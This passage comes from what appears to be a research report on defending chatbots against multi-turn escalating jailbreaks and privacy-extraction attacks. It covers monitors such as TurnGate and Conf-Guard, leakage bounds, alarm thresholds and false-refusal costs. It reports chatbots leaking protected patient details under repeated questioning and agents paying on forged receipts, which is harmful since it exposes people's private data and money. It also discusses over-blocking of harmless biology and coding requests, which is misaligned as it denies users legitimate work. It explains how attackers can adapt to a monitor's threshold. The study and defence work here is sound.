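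For training and testing, an automated attacker questioned a commercial model, GPT-5.2, about chemistry and cybersecurity. Shen and colleagues started from 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each subject and generated 20 conversations from each request, which gave 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless sessions. The harmless sessions use much of the same technical vocabulary as the harmful ones. One model marked the closure turn, where each harmful session ends, and another checked that the information was sufficient at that turn and insufficient one turn earlier. TurnGate, a small model with four billion parameters, first learned to label each turn as pass or block, and then learned by trial and error from the rewards and penalties.

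The table compares it with other defences on sessions from requests it had not trained on. The last three columns cover only harmful sessions. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Reads the draft | Harmless sessions halted | Blocked too early | Blocked at t* | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | Yes | 13.7 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.2, judging the newest reply in context | Yes | 17.4 | 7.3 | 13.9 | 78.7 |
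| GPT-5.2, judging the user's messages together | No | 35.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 41.2 |
| Small model trained on labels for whole sessions | Yes | 39.1 | 62.9 | 28.2 | 8.9 |
| Small model trained on weighted labels for each turn | Yes | 16.0 | 27.8 | 34.3 | 37.9 |
| TurnGate | Yes | 16.6 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 17.7 |

Qwen3Guard missed most of these, although it ranked the CoSafe attacks almost perfectly. The CoSafe attacks end with a harmful question, but each question here may look like ordinary chemistry.

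TurnGate halted about one harmless session in six. That is a high rate, but these sessions were chosen because they resembled attacks, and ordinary customers would probably trigger it less often. The other defences also wrongly blocked conversations of this kind. In one harmless academic discussion, Qwen3Guard blocked turn one, the monitor that reads only user messages blocked turn two, and the untrained monitor that reads drafts blocked turn three. TurnGate let the whole discussion through.

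The early blocks, at 40.9 per cent, were all in harmful sessions, so they are less of a problem than they may seem. Going by the published averages, they came about two turns too soon. An operator who is happy to stop an attacker early can count them as successes, in which case TurnGate stopped 82.3 per cent of attacks in time. The effect of early blocking on innocent users already appears in the column for harmless sessions.

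The evidence for reading the draft is weaker than the argument for it. GPT-5.2 did worse when it saw the draft than when it saw only the user's messages, but its instructions also differed. With the draft, it had to judge whether the newest reply was harmful, and without the draft, whether the requests together were leading somewhere harmful. A fair test would train TurnGate with and without the draft and change nothing else.

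The results also depend heavily on the subject. A version trained and tested only on chemistry halted 2.6 per cent of harmless sessions and missed 11.8 per cent of attacks, both lower than the combined version's rates. When tested on cybersecurity, it missed 50.3 per cent of attacks. The version trained on cybersecurity missed 41.2 per cent of chemistry attacks and halted 26.1 per cent of harmless chemistry sessions.

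In a live test of TurnGate, the attacker could back up after a block and try another route. With the fewest attempts allowed, 26 per cent of the attacks succeeded. With five times as many, just under 68 per cent succeeded, compared with about 77 per cent against a competing monitor that infers the user's intention. TurnGate also lowered attack success in 10 of 12 harm categories from other test collections. Economic harm, the category closest to the insurer's problem, was one of those where it made no difference.

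### Small disclosures add up

A closure turn makes the harm look sudden, but information can leak a little at a time, and whatever the user learned before the block stays with them. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure the leak as a change in what the attacker believes. If p₀ is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before the conversation and p₁ is the confidence afterwards, the leakage is

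p₁ × log(p₁ ÷ p₀).

Suppose a stranger thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a policyholder claimed for a particular illness, and the chatbot's replies raise this to 90 per cent. The leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent is also ninefold, but its leakage is only about 0.02, because the stranger still thinks the illness claim is very unlikely.

Now suppose a defence keeps the expected leakage of any single reply to at most ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that k replies leak at most

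k × ε + D.

D accounts for dependence between replies. It is zero if, once the secret is fixed, the replies carry no further information about one another. It can be large when replies reveal something only when combined, like an encrypted file and its key.

If D is zero and the operator wants to guarantee a total of no more than 1, each reply can leak at most 0.2 in a five-turn conversation and 0.02 in a fifty-turn one. Adding the leaks gives an upper bound on the total, and replies that repeat one another may leak much less. But an operator who checks each reply separately and allows the same small leak every time has no fixed limit on the total.

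The paper also describes a defence that meets such a limit. The chatbot gives its real answer with probability ε divided by the largest expected leakage any single answer could cause, and otherwise returns an empty reply. If that largest leakage is 0.8 and ε is 0.2, the user gets a real answer a quarter of the time. Harmless users also lose three quarters of the usefulness, because the method treats all users the same. At fifty turns, with ε at 0.02, they would get a real answer one time in forty.

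Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence with this guarantee also limits what a harmless user can learn, so no method avoids the trade-off entirely. The limit tightens as the user's question gets closer to the forbidden one, and it is tightest for the bereaved spouse, who wants exactly the same information as the first caller.

The insurer can lift the limit for the spouse once the identity system confirms who they are. A general-purpose chatbot answering chemistry questions usually has no comparable list of people entitled to the answer. Its operator also can't calculate the worst case over every possible question and every attacker's prior beliefs. The theorem is therefore more useful as a warning about separate checks than as a procedure to follow.

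Its formula assumes a defence that has no record of what it released earlier, which is realistic when an attacker can open independent conversations. Within one session, the software can keep a running total of what it has released, give full answers at first, and restrict them as the total nears its limit.

Glukhov and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of attack that call for intervention at different points. In some escalating conversations, the chatbot eventually produces something prohibited, and an output filter may catch it. In others, every answer is permissible and the user puts the answers together. These chats have no execution stage, so a defence that acts only at that stage will never be triggered.

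### An audit of repeated questioning

In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) measured how often private details leak under persistent questioning. In one of their tests, a chatbot represents a hospital and answers an insurer's questions so that the insurer can approve a claim. The chatbot has the patient's record, with each item labelled as shareable or protected. A second model plays the insurer and tries to learn a protected item within 100 turns while appearing to process the claim. A third model, the auditor, is given the protected item and checks after every turn whether it has leaked.

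The chatbot leaked the patient's family medical history in 13 of 20 sessions when the questioner planned several steps ahead, and in 15 of 20 when it chose a new tactic after each reply. People reading the transcripts found one more leak in each set that the auditor had missed. An older attack that asked single questions, with no memory of earlier answers, succeeded in 3 of 20 with the same number of attempts. The chatbot ran on a mid-sized open model from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current models, but the gap between questioning with and without memory is more likely to last.

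With harmless questioners, the chatbot finished nearly all its tasks in two to five turns and leaked nothing. Most successful attacks took ten to twenty turns. On a narrow task, an unusually long session is therefore some reason to check identity again before releasing more, but a weak one, because the harmless questioners were efficient programs and a grieving customer may well need twelve turns. Waiting for a session to grow long would also miss quick leaks. In a related test about confidential meetings, the risk per turn peaked between turns 10 and 20 for the questioner that planned ahead, but at the start for the one that improvised.

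The chatbot leaked some information without stating it. For example, it told one questioner that the patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the questioner correctly inferred depression. Das and colleagues counted both direct statements and inferences like this one, and found that patients' mental health conditions leaked in 60 to 70 per cent of sessions. The questioner also guessed a mental health condition for every patient who had none, usually after general talk about common illnesses. Vague answers can therefore also harm someone by suggesting a false conclusion.

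The auditor raised no false alarms about direct leaks, but it flagged them only after they had happened. In the test about confidential meetings, it took two to three turns on average to detect a leak, even though it had been given the secret. Das and colleagues built it to measure leaks, not to block them. An insurer could adapt it to do so, because the insurer's software also holds the protected values and can compare each draft reply with them before release. That would help more with direct statements than with clues like the prescription. It would be safer still to withhold the claim file from the model until the caller has proved entitlement, unlike in the audit, where the chatbot had the whole record from the first turn.

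A fixed set of simulated questioners will become less informative as attackers adapt. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) therefore describes a method that alternates between improving the attacker and improving the defence, using language models to analyse the simulated conversations and work out what to change. An operator could use a similar method to test its rules for turns three and four before real callers do.

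### Answering in part

A model has options at each turn besides a full answer and a refusal. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user might be preparing a celebration, doing schoolwork or building a bomb, and a model trained to comply or refuse has to guess which. OpenAI introduced a different method, safe completion, with GPT-5 in 2025. It trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits.

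*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argues that refusal training is brittle when the user's intent is unclear. It is particularly unsuited to biology and cybersecurity, where a high-level answer may be safe but a detailed, actionable one isn't. Safe-completion training judges the safety of the output instead of classifying users by apparent intent. OpenAI reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with refusal training.

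A chatbot can explain without deciding whether to trust the user, and withhold specific details from anyone who has not shown a right or a need to have them. A harmless user is better off with this partial answer than with a refusal. When an unverified spouse asks about a claim, for example, an insurer's chatbot can explain how claims work and which documents to send without disclosing anything from the file.

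OpenAI's current rules allow such judgements. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) makes harm minimisation one of five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. A new subsection covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what people intend. The two ideas are connected because the foreseeable consequences of a reply at turn four depend on turns one to three. However, an attacker can shape the conversation that the model uses as evidence.

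In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A dual-use question halfway through a long session is one such case.

The objection to partial answers is that they add up. Suppose a dangerous procedure depends on ten details, and the policy allows each reply to contain up to two of them. Every reply passes, and the user can have all ten after five turns. Judging the output instead of the user doesn't solve this if the judge looks at one output at a time. A refusal adds no details, whereas a partial answer may add some and help the user ask a better next question.

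Partial answers also don't work well for some content. A general answer about chemistry can be safe, but a medical claim may have no safe partial version, as the sertraline case shows. An action such as changing a bank account can't be partly carried out either, although the chatbot could fill in the form without submitting it.

Two newer defences choose how to answer based on the session. *TRACE* weighs two hypotheses about the user, chooses a suitable type of response and then writes it. Its training uses every turn together with the conversation up to that point, and rewards the model when its reply matches the correct action. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the user's underlying intent at each turn and commit to a decision before writing. In one version, the model can comply, refuse or safely redirect the user. Another version learns from a simple rule that compares each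 decision with whether the conversation was really harmful. In that version the model can only comply or refuse, probably because a label of harmful or harmless can't be used to judge whether a redirection was right.

In both systems, the model that writes the partial answer also decides how much detail is safe. A separate check on the draft may be better at catching excessive detail. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that models recognise harmful content more reliably when evaluating a text than when writing one.

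That check would need to count details across the session. With a limit of four, both the user seeking the ten details and a chemistry teacher asking the same questions would get only general information from turn three onwards. The insurer can list the fields of a claim in advance and count them exactly, but nobody can list every detail that might contribute to a chemical weapon or a break-in. A general-purpose chatbot therefore has to rely on a model to judge what the released details amount to.

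## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring false alarms

The operator of any session audit has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also halts more harmless sessions. Error rates for single messages are a poor guide to this choice, because the audit runs at every turn and one alarm halts the session.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a check wrongly raises an alarm on 0.5 per cent of harmless turns. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of n turns is

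1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ.

If each turn independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a harmless 30-turn session has about a 14 per cent chance of at least one. To keep that chance at 1 per cent, the operator would need a rate per turn of about 0.03 per cent, or one false alarm in 3,000 turns.

The 14 per cent figure is only an illustration, because real errors aren't independent. If a pharmacist's question about doses looks suspicious at turn three, the next one probably will too, so the errors cluster in fewer sessions. At the extreme, if the check is wrong at every turn of a few sessions and never in the others, the session rate stays at 0.5 per cent. Finding where a particular check falls between these figures requires testing it on whole sessions.

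*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests detectors by flagging a whole conversation if any turn raises an alarm. One classifier flagged every conversation, harmful or harmless. Its accuracy was still 63 per cent, because 63 per cent of the conversations were harmful. The paper's own detector missed 4 per cent of the harmful conversations and flagged 22 per cent of the harmless ones when it read the user's earlier messages. When it read only the newest message, it missed 6 per cent and flagged 51 per cent.

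The same problem affects any test repeated on a stream of data. *Who Drifted* (2026) measures it for programs that detect changes in how a language model grades answers. A standard test, repeated on a moving window of recent results, raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67 per cent of those from another. A test designed for continuous checking did so in about 3 per cent.

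The better test uses an e-process, which works like a gambler who starts with £1 and bets at each turn that the session is not harmless, at odds that give no expected profit if it is harmless. In a harmless session, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the session lasts. An audit that raises its alarm at 20 would therefore halt at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) warns that this limit doesn't automatically hold if the software restarts the process at several points and uses the highest result. A session audit might do that whenever the user changes the subject. Setting fair odds also requires knowing what harmless sessions look like, which varies between users.

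A simpler method is to set the threshold using whole harmless sessions. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for a monitor that looks for answers that get worse in long dialogues. The monitor uses the most sensitive threshold that keeps the share of unchanged dialogues with any alarm below a chosen limit. For a chatbot, the harmless sessions would have to be as long and varied as real ones.

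Mishra and colleagues set thresholds to catch 90 per cent of the attacks in their own eight-turn sessions, then ran the detectors on about 1,000 ordinary ShareGPT conversations with 2 to 16 user messages. CRA-Net, their small neural network, wrongly flagged 11.6 per cent of these conversations with the threshold from the original sessions and 20 per cent with the one from the paraphrased sessions. Their weighted-sum detector flagged none, but it was poor at telling attacks from harmless sessions.

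### When escalation is rare

Most alarms can be false even when the false refusal rate is low. Suppose one session in 1,000 is escalating, and the audit halts 90 per cent of the escalating sessions and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 sessions:

| Kind of session | Number | Halted |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 halted sessions, or 1.8 per cent, are escalating. The false refusal rate would have to fall to 0.09 per cent for half of the halted sessions to be escalating. These figures are also illustrative, since few operators know how many of their sessions are escalating.

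Security researchers call the mistake of ignoring this the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, credits Stefan Axelsson with applying the concept in 2000 to software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson argued that such software needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher found that researchers still had no clear idea how low the false alarm rate had to be.

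AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so it can't show how many alarms will be false when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2 per cent of the agents' runs are attacks, the detector raises 12.2 false alarms for every correct one. When 0.1 per cent are attacks, its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) falls to 0.4 per cent. The detector flagged 11.8 per cent of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7 per cent of more difficult ones, so the choice of harmless examples matters about as much as the rarity of attacks.

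Low precision may still be acceptable if a false alarm does little harm. With the invented costs in the insurer example, an alarm that is right 1.8 per cent of the time would justify holding a change of payout account, but would not quite justify refusing a claim request.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes a similar point about phone fraud, where more false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm triggers a callback before a large transfer than if it blocks a routine call. It also suggests checking only at high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. If one payout change in 50 were fraudulent, the same 90 per cent detection rate and 5 per cent false-alarm rate would mean that 27 per cent of alarms were correct. The paper advises operators to report precision over a plausible range of attack rates, since they rarely know the true one.

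A second check on flagged sessions can also remove false alarms. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) found that two judges in sequence raised significantly fewer false alarms than the better one alone. The better judge alone had a false alarm rate of 3.2 per cent, so if one request in 100 were an attack, about three quarters of its blocks would be mistakes. But if any one of several layers can block on its own, their false alarms add up. *CivicShield* (2026) estimates a combined rate of 7.8 per cent for a government chatbot with seven layers.

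Published figures from real traffic are scarce. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's earlier classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. When Anthropic released the more capable Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the new safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure includes correct alarms, so it isn't a false refusal rate. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

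Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including a safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which reduced biology-related alarms by about 85 per cent in its tests. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless biology from dual-use biology, so the reduction didn't come only from a looser threshold. By contrast, when Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 after suspending access, a new cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

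### Conf-Guard, a threshold with a guarantee

An operator can also choose the share of attacks that the defence must stop and derive the threshold from it. Conf-Guard, by Zhang and colleagues, does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any score into a decision with a known error rate. Conf-Guard calculates the threshold from malicious conversations in which someone has marked the first harmful reply.

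The software computes the score at every turn, and a low score is suspicious. One version starts with a guard model's estimate of whether the newest reply is harmful, then lowers the score further if the reply differs from even the five most similar replies in a collection of harmless conversations. Any other score would work, as long as nobody chose or trained it using the calibration conversations.

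The stopping rule halts the session the first time the score falls to the threshold λ or below. The software checks each draft reply before releasing it, so the user doesn't see the one that triggered the alarm. Suppose a malicious conversation has scores of 6.0, 5.1, 3.2, 1.4 and 0.9, and the first harmful reply is at turn four. The lowest threshold that works for this conversation is 1.4, which halts it at turn four. A threshold of 1.0 halts it at turn five, after the user has read the harmful reply.

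For each malicious conversation in the calibration set, the operator finds the lowest threshold λ that stops it in time. With n conversations and a target γ, Conf-Guard picks the lowest λ that stops at least (n + 1) × γ of them in time. For 60 conversations and a target of 90 per cent, that is 61 × 0.9 = 54.9, so the threshold must stop at least 55. The operator sorts the 60 values from low to high and takes the 55th.

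Conf-Guard is guaranteed to have at least a 90 per cent probability of stopping a new malicious conversation in time, provided that the conversation comes from the same source as the 60 old ones. In that case, when the lowest working thresholds of all 61 conversations are sorted, the new conversation's threshold is equally likely to be in any of the 61 places. The probability that it falls within the first 55 places is 55/61, or 90.2 per cent. For the first 54 places, the probability would be only 88.5 per cent.

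This reasoning assumes that the 61 conversations are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference. The turns within a conversation can depend on one another in any way, and the attacker can adapt from turn to turn. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could meet the condition by picking attackers at random from a pool and having them attack the chatbot. The new conversation would have to come from the same pool of attackers.

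Always halting would also satisfy the guarantee, because a chatbot that never replies never gives a harmful reply. Conf-Guard does this when the calibration set is too small. With five conversations and a 90 per cent target, for example, the threshold would have to stop 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 of the five, which is impossible. A 90 per cent target needs at least nine conversations, and a 99 per cent target needs at least 99. The guarantee doesn't limit false refusals, however large the calibration set is. Their number depends on how well the score separates attacks from harmless conversations.

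The 90 per cent is also an average over possible calibration sets. An operator has only one set, which may by chance give a threshold that is too lenient. With 60 conversations and no tied scores, the true share of attacks stopped would usually be between about 82 and 96 per cent. Zhang and colleagues repeated the calibration 200 times at each size and found that the spread narrowed as the set grew, mostly while the set was still small.

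### How many attacks got through

To test Conf-Guard, Zhang and colleagues had one language model attack another. The attacking model received a malicious goal and instructions covering 13 known strategies and 10 topics. The target was either a normal chatbot or one instructed to comply more readily. The second kind made it easier to see what the guard itself stopped. Three people checked a tenth of the malicious conversations from the compliant chatbots and agreed with 95.5 per cent of the automatic labels on average.

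They also built a set from harmless WildChat conversations and prompts that people had written to attack chatbots. A language model supplied the replies to the attacks. The table compares this set with one of the synthetic sets, with the compliant chatbot and the same guard model used in both.

| False refusal rate allowed | Attack success, synthetic set | Attack success, human attacks |
|---|---|---|
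| 1% | 6.3% | 75.3% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 47.2% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| 15% | 1.4% | 19.1% |

At a 5 per cent false refusal rate, Conf-Guard stopped nearly all the synthetic attacks but only about half the human ones. The guarantee held in both cases, because the target that produced this rate was 97 per cent for the synthetic attacks and 44.5 per cent for the human ones. An operator who wanted to stop 90 per cent of the human attacks would probably have to halt more than 15 per cent of harmless conversations.

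Besides the human attackers, the harmless conversations may contribute to the gap. In the synthetic set they are machine-written, while in the human set they come from real users, whose messages are more varied and easier to mistake for attacks. The human set is also small, with 89 attacks and 89 harmless conversations in the test, so a 5 per cent false refusal rate means wrongly refusing about four people, and the margin of error on the 47.2 per cent is more than ten points either way.

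Conf-Guard still did better on the human attacks than any guard model used alone. The best of those models let 56.2 per cent of the attacks through at the same false refusal rate. On the synthetic set in the table, the best guard model alone let only 3.8 per cent through, so the improved score made little difference.

### Attacks missing from the calibration set

Zhang and colleagues also broke the exchangeability condition on purpose by calibrating on 10 of the 13 strategies and testing on the other three. The share of attacks stopped in time still reached the target in most cases, but it fell short in some, such as when the score came from Llama Prompt Guard 2, a very small model for screening prompts.

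This is a fairly easy test, because the same language model carried out all 13 strategies on the same topics and against the same chatbot. It also could not learn from the guard. A real attacker can see when a session ends, reword the last few messages and try again until the score stays above the threshold. Conversations written in response to the threshold are not interchangeable with the ones used to set it, so the 90 per cent figure no longer applies to them.

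The insurer could collect new attacks and recalibrate, but attackers would again have time to adapt to the new threshold. Zhang and colleagues mention statistical corrections for shifts between calibration and use but leave them to future work. Such corrections usually require some knowledge of how the attacks have changed. It is safer to treat the guarantee as applying only to the attackers whom the operator hired.

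### Agreeing on the conversation but not the turn

Calibration also assumes that somebody can identify the first harmful reply. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, show how uncertain this can be. Most of them work at Sword Health, which developed a safety layer for chatbots used by people in distress. A small model checks each message, along with the earlier turns, for signs that the user may harm themselves or others. A second model then confirms or rejects the alarm. The study used simulated users with profiles based on real accounts of mental health problems, and five psychologists labelled the conversations turn by turn.

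The system detected 92 per cent of the conversations that contained risk, but only 57 per cent of the individual risky turns. In 146 of the 264 risky conversations (55.3 per cent), its first alarm came at the turn the psychologists had marked. The alarm was early in 1.9 per cent, one turn late in 14 per cent and at least two turns late in 20.8 per cent. In the remaining 8 per cent, the system apparently raised no alarm.

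When more than one psychologist saw risk in a conversation, they chose the same starting turn in 61.3 per cent of cases and were more than one turn apart in 25.4 per cent. The system matched the marked turn about as often, in 60.1 per cent of cases, if the conversations it missed are left out. Much of its apparent timing error may therefore reflect disagreement among psychologists about when a worrying conversation becomes dangerous.

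The way Areias and colleagues combined the labels probably made the system's alarms look later than they were. They counted a turn as risky if even one psychologist flagged it, so the most cautious psychologist determined when the risk began. This rule suits a setting where a missed warning can lead to a death, but it also means fewer alarms count as false. When a majority had to agree, the share of alarms about harm to others that were correct fell from 84 to 55 per cent.

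The study's results also suggest that false alarms cluster in certain conversations. The system wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of safe turns and 15 per cent of safe conversations. Most conversations had more than ten turns, and if errors were independent, a 4 per cent rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about a third of ten-turn conversations. The comparison is rough because the 4 per cent includes safe turns in risky conversations.

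The insurer has less of this uncertainty because its log records when claim details leave the database. A chatbot that discusses chemistry has no such record, so its operator should have several people mark the turn and report how far their marks differ. A one-turn gap between the alarm and the mark means little if the raters are often two turns apart.

### Reporting speed together with false alarms

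A detector that raises an alarm at turn one of every session has the best possible turns to detection, and nobody could use it. The same applies to other measures when they appear alone:

| Measure | How a poor detector can score well |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Halt every session |
| False refusal rate | Never halt a session |
| Turns to detection | Alarm at turn one, or catch only the obvious attacks |
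| Accuracy | Flag everything in a test made up mostly of attacks |
| Precision | Use a test where attacks are far more common than in real traffic |

The average detection time should account for missed attacks. Suppose one detector catches nine of ten attacks, at turn four on average, and another catches two of ten, at turn two on average. The second looks faster if the averages include only caught attacks. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026), which tests detectors of machine-written text, avoids this by counting each miss as one step beyond the end of the text. In ten-turn sessions, a miss would count as turn eleven, so the averages would be 4.7 for the first detector and 9.2 for the second.

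For gradual escalation, auditors also have to compare the turn when the alarm fires with the turn when the harm occurs. *SafeDream* (2026) reports a measure called Lead, the number of turns from the alarm to the chatbot's compliance with the harmful request. A positive Lead means the alarm came first. The paper reports Lead alongside the false positive rate and uses harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks. An average Lead can still hide late alarms, because one alarm five turns early and another three turns late average to one turn early.

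*SpecGuard* instead plots the share of all attacks detected by each point in the conversation. Missed attacks stay in the total, so the curve ends at the overall detection rate. The horizontal axis is the fraction of the conversation completed, which makes attacks of different lengths comparable. But an operator can't know during a session whether turn five is the middle or the end, so they would also need the results by turn number.

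Each session should count once, however often the filter flags it. Giovanny and colleagues explain that once an attack is in the history, a filter may flag it again at every later turn, so counting flags would make the filter look more effective than it is. They count a harmless session as a false alarm if the filter flags it at any point. Measuring this rate precisely takes many sessions. Their highest rate, 50 per cent, comes from 20 sessions, so the true figure could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. Results should also be split by session length, since a 2 per cent rate is harder to achieve over fifty turns than over five.

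### Do attackers succeed through escalation or through repetition?

A conversation of several turns also gives an attacker more attempts than a single message does, and automated attackers often reword a refused request or start over. Critics of multi-turn tests therefore argue that much of the weakness these tests measure comes from the extra attempts and would also appear with repeated single messages.

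If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt. Over 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60 per cent, although the attack itself is no better.

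They also tested repetition without conversation by sending Llama 2, a model from 2023, the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with the wording unchanged. Their stricter evaluator had counted no successes in the main test, which used one reply per request. With 100 replies per request, it counted at least one harmful reply for half of the requests. Some of these successes may be errors, because the evaluator had 100 chances per request to misjudge a reply, and some replies were incoherent.

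*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five multi-turn attacks with up to 50 exchanges each, then again with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. On GPT-5, a 2025 model, the tighter limits lowered the success rates of three attacks by 20 to 35 percentage points. The other two changed much less, with one falling 5.7 points and the other rising 0.8.

Success rates on GPT-5 fell further when three automated judges all had to agree. One attack dropped from 81.1 per cent under its original conditions to 11.3 per cent with the smaller budget and stricter judging. The most successful attack under these conditions still reached 25.2 per cent. *MT-JailBench* therefore partly supports the objection but doesn't settle it, because the limited attacks could still retry and the comparison didn't include single messages with the same number of attempts.

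The hospital test by Das and colleagues did include that comparison, and building on earlier answers succeeded more than four times as often as asking a single question. The sample was small, but repetition can't explain a difference that large.

The advantage attackers gain from a conversation may also be limited to certain kinds of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) compares single messages with conversations in attacks on payment agents. In one category, which relied on forged receipts, 112 of 2,183 conversations led to a payment, compared with 1 of 2,184 single messages. In the other six categories combined, 18 of about 34,000 conversations and 9 of about 36,000 single messages did. Nearly all of the difference came from forged evidence that the agent accepted, so an average over all the categories would wrongly suggest a general weakness to long conversations.

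A simple limit on retries may stop someone who keeps rewording a refused request, because they leave a series of refusals in the session record. It would not stop the insurer's first caller, who receives four helpful answers and never has to retry. If the attacks in a test rely mainly on retries, a program that only counts refusals can look like a good session audit.

Tests of defences should therefore state how many attempts the attacker had, since extra attempts more than doubled the success rate against TurnGate.

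## What the system does after an alarm, and what the checks cost

The system can respond to an alarm without ending the session. When attacks are rare, most alarms concern harmless users, so the operator needs responses that stop attackers but let harmless users continue. The table lists eight, starting with the least disruptive to a harmless user. The third column shows how each would affect the bereaved spouse, whom the insurer's audit wrongly flagged at turn four.

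| Response | What happens | Effect on the spouse | What restores normal service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a clarifying question | The chatbot asks for a missing fact | Answers one more question | An answer that checks out |
| Answer more generally | The chatbot explains but withholds protected details | Learns how claims work, but not what is in this one | A fresh check on the next request |
| Apply stricter rules | The software wants new proof before each disclosure | Repeats the identity check | Passing it |
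| Route to a stronger model | A slower, more careful model writes the reply | Waits a little longer | The next message, or the end of the session |
| Lock tools | Lookups and account changes stop | Can only ask general questions | A passed check or an employee's decision |
| Require confirmation | The software holds an action until someone confirms it outside the chat | Notices nothing, having asked for no action | The confirmation |
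| Send to a person | An employee takes over | Waits, but can explain and send papers | The employee's decision |
| End the session | The chatbot stops answering | Starts again, probably with the same questions | A new session |

The first caller would rank these responses differently. Ending the session delays that caller by a minute or two, while requiring confirmation from outside the chat can defeat the whole plan.

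A clarifying question helps only if the insurer can check the answer. Both callers can give a good reason for wanting to see the claim, but only the spouse can quote the reference number from the insurer's letter about the death certificate. An employee who takes over needs the session record as well as the transcript, because the transcript contains everything the first caller wrote to sound entitled to see the claim.

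The insurer can also combine responses. At turn four, it could lock the claim lookup, let the chatbot explain how to register as entitled, and offer to put the spouse in touch with an employee. The spouse would lose some time but still get help.

### Sending the conversation to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a feature that switches models within a conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT might move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism*, OpenAI had originally planned the feature for signs of acute distress because it said reasoning models give safer answers and resist manipulation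 better. The Decoder later reported that users could only find out about a switch by asking the chatbot.

By 2026 OpenAI was placing more emphasis on training the main model to notice how a conversation had developed. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50 per cent improvement could be a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90. The work covers only those two subjects, though OpenAI may extend it to biology and cybersecurity.

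OpenAI describes a different response for biology and cybersecurity in its help pages for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model. The software pauses a suspicious request while an additional automated check runs, then either continues the reply or withholds it. A user who doesn't want to wait may be able to retry with a faster, less capable model that doesn't use this check.

Anthropic also moves flagged requests to a less capable model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that most blocked requests to the Fable models, which have the strongest abilities in biology and cybersecurity, go to an Opus model instead. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. OpenAI's 2025 router was meant to bring better judgement to a conversation with someone in distress, whereas Anthropic switches to a weaker model because its strongest could give dangerous technical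 help. A biologist with a harmless request still gets an answer, but a poorer one.

Neither kind of switch would protect the insurer at turn four. The harm there comes from disclosing the contents of the claim file, which a weak model can do as well as a strong one.

### Getting back to normal

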